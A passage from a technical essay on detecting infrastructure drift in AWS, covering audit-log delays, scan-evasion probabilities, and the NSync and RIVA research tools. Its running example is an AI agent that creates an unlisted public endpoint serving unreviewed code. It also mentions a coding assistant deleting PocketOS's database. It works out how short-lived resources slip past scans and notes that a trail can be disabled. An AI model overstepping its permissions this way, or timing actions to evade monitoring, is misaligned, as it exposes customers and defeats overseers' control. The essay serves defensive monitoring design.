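CloudTrail typically delivers a record about five minutes after the call, but AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* adds that this time isn't guaranteed. If the bucket that receives the logs is unreachable, AWS keeps trying to deliver them for 30 days. For a quicker response, customers can have EventBridge, a service that passes events between programs, react to what CloudTrail records. AWS's *CloudTrail supported services and integrations* describes EventBridge's stream of events as near real-time.

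AWS Config can record continuously or once a day. With continuous recording, AWS sends notifications within minutes of a change, although AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the timing as "best effort". AWS's *Recording Frequency* explains that with daily recording, a customer receives only the latest state from the past 24 hours, and only if it differs from the previous record. A function that the agent created and deleted between two daily records would probably not appear in either.

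| Source | Usual delay | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail log files | About 5 minutes on average | No guaranteed maximum |
| Config, continuous recording | Minutes | Up to 92 hours to show the deletion of some types |
| Config, daily recording | Up to 24 hours | Omits earlier states from the same day |
| Resource Explorer | A few minutes | Up to 36 hours for the first index |

The figures for Resource Explorer come from AWS's *Troubleshooting Resource Explorer search issues*.

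Even continuous recording can miss brief changes. If someone changes a resource several times within a few minutes, AWS Config records only the final configuration. An agent could make a private bucket public, run a two-minute test and make the bucket private again, and Config might record nothing unusual.

CloudTrail would normally record both the call that opens an address and the call that closes it, but AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* warns that the entries in its log files aren't in order. A program therefore shouldn't assume that the later entry in a file was the later call. It should query the address itself to find out whether it is open now.

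### How long an unlisted resource can last

Suppose the company scans its account every T minutes. It takes d minutes for a new resource to show up in the inventory and for a program to process the result, and another r minutes to remove the resource. In the worst case, the agent's endpoint appears in the inventory just after a scan and has to wait for the next one. The longest possible exposure window is therefore

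W = T + d + r.

If the agent creates endpoints at random times, the wait for a scan averages T/2, so the average window is T/2 + d + r.

A resource that the agent deletes by itself may disappear before any scan finds it. If it exists for L minutes, and L is less than T, a scan falls within its lifetime with probability L/T. It escapes with probability

1 − L/T.

A function that lives for 10 minutes therefore escapes an hourly scan five times in six. The table gives the results for other schedules, with d = 10 minutes and r = 30 minutes.

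| Time between scans | Longest window | Average window | Chance that a 10-minute function escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 55 minutes | 47.5 minutes | 33% |
| 1 hour | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes | 83% |
| 1 day | 24 hours 40 minutes | 12 hours 40 minutes | 99.3% |
| 1 week | 7 days 40 minutes | 3 days 12 hours 40 minutes | 99.9% |

Repeated tests are easier to catch. If the agent creates ten such functions at unrelated times, the chance that an hourly scan misses all of them is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%.

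These probabilities assume that the agent's timing is unrelated to the scan schedule. Scans that run on the hour always miss a function that exists from five past until quarter past, and an agent that tests on a regular timetable could create such functions by accident. The company could instead scan at one random moment in each hour. The scans would then miss a 10-minute function 83–84% of the time, whenever it started. But two scans could be almost two hours apart, which raises the longest window to nearly 2T + d + r.

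A program that reads the audit log doesn't wait for a scan, so its window is d + r. With five minutes for the log to arrive and 30 for removal, the window is 35 minutes. The program can also detect a function that no longer exists, since the log still holds the call that created it. However, AWS guarantees no maximum delay for the log, so the company can't calculate the longest possible window for this method. It makes sense to use both methods, the log for speed and the scan for when the log is late or incomplete.

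The removal time r often matters more than either method. If a person has to approve each deletion, and the agent creates an endpoint at six on Friday evening, nobody may look at it until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later. Scanning more often wouldn't shorten that delay.

### From "never" to "not for long"

Reconciliation supports a weaker statement than the original proof:

- if the inventory covers every type of resource that can serve a build, in every account and region where someone could create one,
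- and every scan runs on schedule and returns complete results,
- and every removal succeeds within r minutes,
- then no unlisted public endpoint exists for longer than T + d + r.

A short-lived function that every scan misses doesn't contradict this statement, because it is gone before the time limit. However, the company never learns that the function broke the release rule.

The statement also doesn't limit how often the rule can fail. Suppose the company removes the agent's endpoint after 100 minutes, and the agent creates another because its test has stopped working. If this repeats, each endpoint stays within the time limit, but the public can reach unreviewed code almost all day. A program that finds an unlisted endpoint should therefore also suspend the permission that allowed the agent to create it.

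Some effects of a resource remain after it is deleted. While the test endpoint is open, a stranger might find a flaw in the unreviewed code and use it to copy customer records. Deleting the endpoint stops further copying but doesn't recover the copies already made. The company may not be able to tell what the stranger took because, according to AWS's *WKLD.07*, the default log doesn't include reads of individual stored files.

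The function might also have stored a build in the artifact bucket, created a role or sent data to a server elsewhere. Each of these needs its own clean-up, and roles should come first because their permissions may allow everything else to be recreated. Deleting the function too quickly can also destroy the evidence of what it did, so it is usually better to close its public address immediately and keep the function until someone has examined it.

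### NSync: updating the files from the audit log

Once engineers have found an unlisted resource, they may want to keep it, which means writing it into the Terraform files. NSync, the system that Yang and colleagues present in their paper on reconciliation, does this automatically. It begins with the audit log:

1. A program discards calls that only read information, along with repeated attempts at the same call.
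2. A language model labels each remaining call as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something.
3. The program groups the calls by resource and keeps only their lasting effect. A resource that someone created and didn't delete counts as new.
4. An agent edits the Terraform files to match. One of its tools reports which differences remain, and another makes it review its own edits.
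5. After a success, the agent can save what it learned about the project for next time.

The filtering matters because most events in a log are irrelevant. In the largest project the researchers tested, an average log held about 3,736 events, and only about eight of them changed anything.

The researchers tested NSync on 372 changes to five public Terraform projects. They took most of the changes from AWS's guides to routine operations. They made each change by applying an altered copy of the Terraform files from a separate workspace, so the altered copy gave them an exact answer to compare with NSync's edits. The baseline was an agent with the same language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only general tools for editing files and running commands.

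The results use pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, and pass@3, which counts a change as solved if at least one of three attempts is right.

| Project | Resources | Pass@3, baseline | Pass@3, NSync | Pass@1, baseline | Pass@1, NSync |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lab12 | 47 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| ssm3 | 66 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| flask | 74 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| live-score | 193 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
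| mega-mesh | 1,930 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Overall | | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.80 |

NSync also processed about a third fewer tokens, the units of text that language models read and write. The tool that reports remaining differences mattered most. Without it, pass@3 on the live-score project fell from 0.98 to 0.60.

The overall pass@1 figure of 0.80 is more realistic for the company. The researchers could pick out the correct attempt because they had the answer, which the company would not have. The company could run `terraform plan` on each attempt, but if an attempt left out an unlisted resource, Terraform would report no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an old model, so a current one would probably do better.

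The scores measure how well NSync records a change, not whether the change should stay. The baseline often failed because it concluded that the right fix was to apply the existing files, which would have undone the change. The test counted this as an error, but it would have been the correct decision for an endpoint that serves unreviewed code.

### Do the logs record every change?

NSync depends on a premise that Yang and colleagues state without qualification, that audit services record all changes to infrastructure, whichever interface people use. This is nearly true of ordinary creation calls on AWS, which is why the audit log is such a good source. AWS's documentation nevertheless leaves several exceptions:

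- AWS does not consider a service supported by CloudTrail while it is in preview or if it has no public API.
- A trail, the setting that saves events to a bucket, delivers only the events that match its configuration. Someone can narrow that configuration, deliberately or by mistake.
- Data events are missing unless the customer pays for them.

An identity with enough permission can also turn off a CloudTrail trail. CloudTrail logs calls to its own API, so the company should set an alarm for that call and deny the agent permission to make it. AWS logs do not cover servers that the agent rents from another provider.

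A company that wants to keep its files up to date can tolerate these exceptions, because an omission only leaves a file out of date for longer. They are more serious for a company that relies on the log to enforce the release rule, because an agent that publishes code through a preview service may never appear in the log.

NSync raises a similar problem because it discards any resource that someone created and later deleted. This is sensible if the aim is to describe the account as it is now, but a test endpoint that existed for ten minutes still broke the release rule during that time. A program that checks the rule should read the same log and keep these pairs of creation and deletion events.

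### RIVA: checking the specification line by line

*RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) approaches drift from the opposite direction, starting with the specification and checking whether the deployment matches each line. It mainly addresses the risk that an agent's tools return wrong answers without an error message.

RIVA has two agents. One picks a property from the specification and decides whether the evidence supports it. The other writes and runs the commands that gather the evidence. The first agent may reach a conclusion only after at least two different commands have tested the same property, because two different methods are unlikely to fail in the same way. To check that a server is reachable, for example, the agents might ping it and also send it a message.

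The researchers tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark in which agents detect, locate and diagnose faults in cloud applications. When they made one monitoring tool return nothing, a standard single agent solved 27.3% of the tasks and RIVA solved 50.0%. With every tool working, the single agent solved 28.0% and RIVA solved 43.8%. When they required three different commands instead of two, RIVA solved no tasks, because the benchmark had too few ways to test each property. The tasks concern faults in general, so the results are only indirect evidence about drift.

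RIVA would not normally find the agent's test endpoint. It would confirm that the listed endpoint, service and bucket have the settings in the specification, but nothing in the specification would prompt it to look for a second endpoint. The company could add a line such as "the account has no other public endpoint". To check that line, a program would have to list every public endpoint in the account, which has the same difficulties as scanning.

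A second check is useful for scans too, because an empty list of functions may mean either that a region has none or that the call failed without an error. Repeating the scan through AWS Config is a weak second check, since Config relies on the same kind of call. Comparing the scan with the audit log is better, because the log is a separate record of what identities did.

### Remove, review or adopt

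After finding an unlisted resource, the company can remove it, leave it in place while a person reviews it, or adopt it by adding it to the Terraform files and the deployment model.

Automatic removal gives the shortest exposure window, but it can do serious damage. Firefly says that 30% to 95% of the resources in its customers' environments are not defined in their code, though it sells software for adopting unlisted resources and so has an interest in a high figure. Even at 30%, a program that deleted everything unlisted would destroy a large part of a working system on its first run. The program would also need permission to delete almost anything, the kind of access that let a coding assistant delete PocketOS's database.

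The case for adopting unlisted resources is that people usually have good reasons for working outside the code, as interviews by Yang and colleagues indicate. If an engineer adds a server during an outage, deleting it may bring the outage back. Leaving it out of the files is also risky, because nobody maintains it and later changes may conflict with it. Firefly therefore recommends generating code for the resource and submitting that code for review by default, rather than deleting or ignoring the resource.

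The interviews show that legitimate changes are common, but not what share of all changes is legitimate. They concern human engineers, who usually know why they made a change and can explain it later. An agent may create a resource because of a misunderstanding, and it can do so many times in an hour. Firefly argues that drift caused by agents accumulates faster than weekly scans can detect it.

The argument against automatic adoption is that it changes the specification to match whatever the agent built. Suppose a tool like NSync adds the test endpoint to the company's files overnight. In the morning, `terraform plan` finds no difference and the inventory contains nothing unlisted. The list is now accurate, but it no longer meets the requirement it was supposed to satisfy, because the public can still reach unreviewed code.

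Yang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They assume in NSync that every change belongs in the files, and they leave deciding which changes to reverse to future work.

The company should choose how to respond to each unlisted resource based on how it could affect the release rule. A program can immediately close an unlisted public address and suspend a new role that can write to the artifact bucket or record approvals. Both steps are easy to reverse if they are mistaken. A private test bucket can stay until someone has time to look at it.

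### Checking the proof again before adoption

Adoption is safe for the proof only if the engineers redo the proof first. The work can follow this order:

1. Close the resource's public address, if it has one.
2. Have a person decide whether the company needs the resource.
3. Write it into a proposed version of the files and the deployment model, with its real settings and links.
4. Compare the proposal with the live resource.
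5. Prove the release rule again for the enlarged model.
6. Have a person approve the proposal, then merge it and reopen the address.

An agent can help with the drafting and the comparison, but it shouldn't be able to approve or merge the proposal, since it could then add resources it created to the list. The comparison in step 4 matters because a proof about an inaccurate draft is useless. If the draft described the test function as private, the proof would succeed even though the real function was still public.

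The test endpoint is an example of what step 5 can reveal. The enlarged model has two endpoints, e₁ and e₂, and nobody approved the build that e₂ is set to serve. An invariant has to hold at the start, so the proof would fail immediately if e₂ were open. The reviewer could fix this by approving the build.

The proof would then fail at a later step. The agent's role can use a single API call to replace the code in its function, and the model now has to include that call as an action. The action doesn't check for approval, so it can put an unapproved build at a public address. The company could fix this by removing the agent's permission to change the function and letting only the listed release process update it. Every action would then preserve the rule again, and the company could adopt the endpoint.

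Some resources don't justify this much work. If the business partner needs the endpoint for only one afternoon, the company could put it on a list of exceptions instead. Firefly recommends that every exception have an owner and an expiry date. But while the exception is open, the release rule doesn't hold for the whole account. The company can claim only that every public endpoint except e₂ serves approved builds, and it has to prove separately that e₂ can't affect the others.
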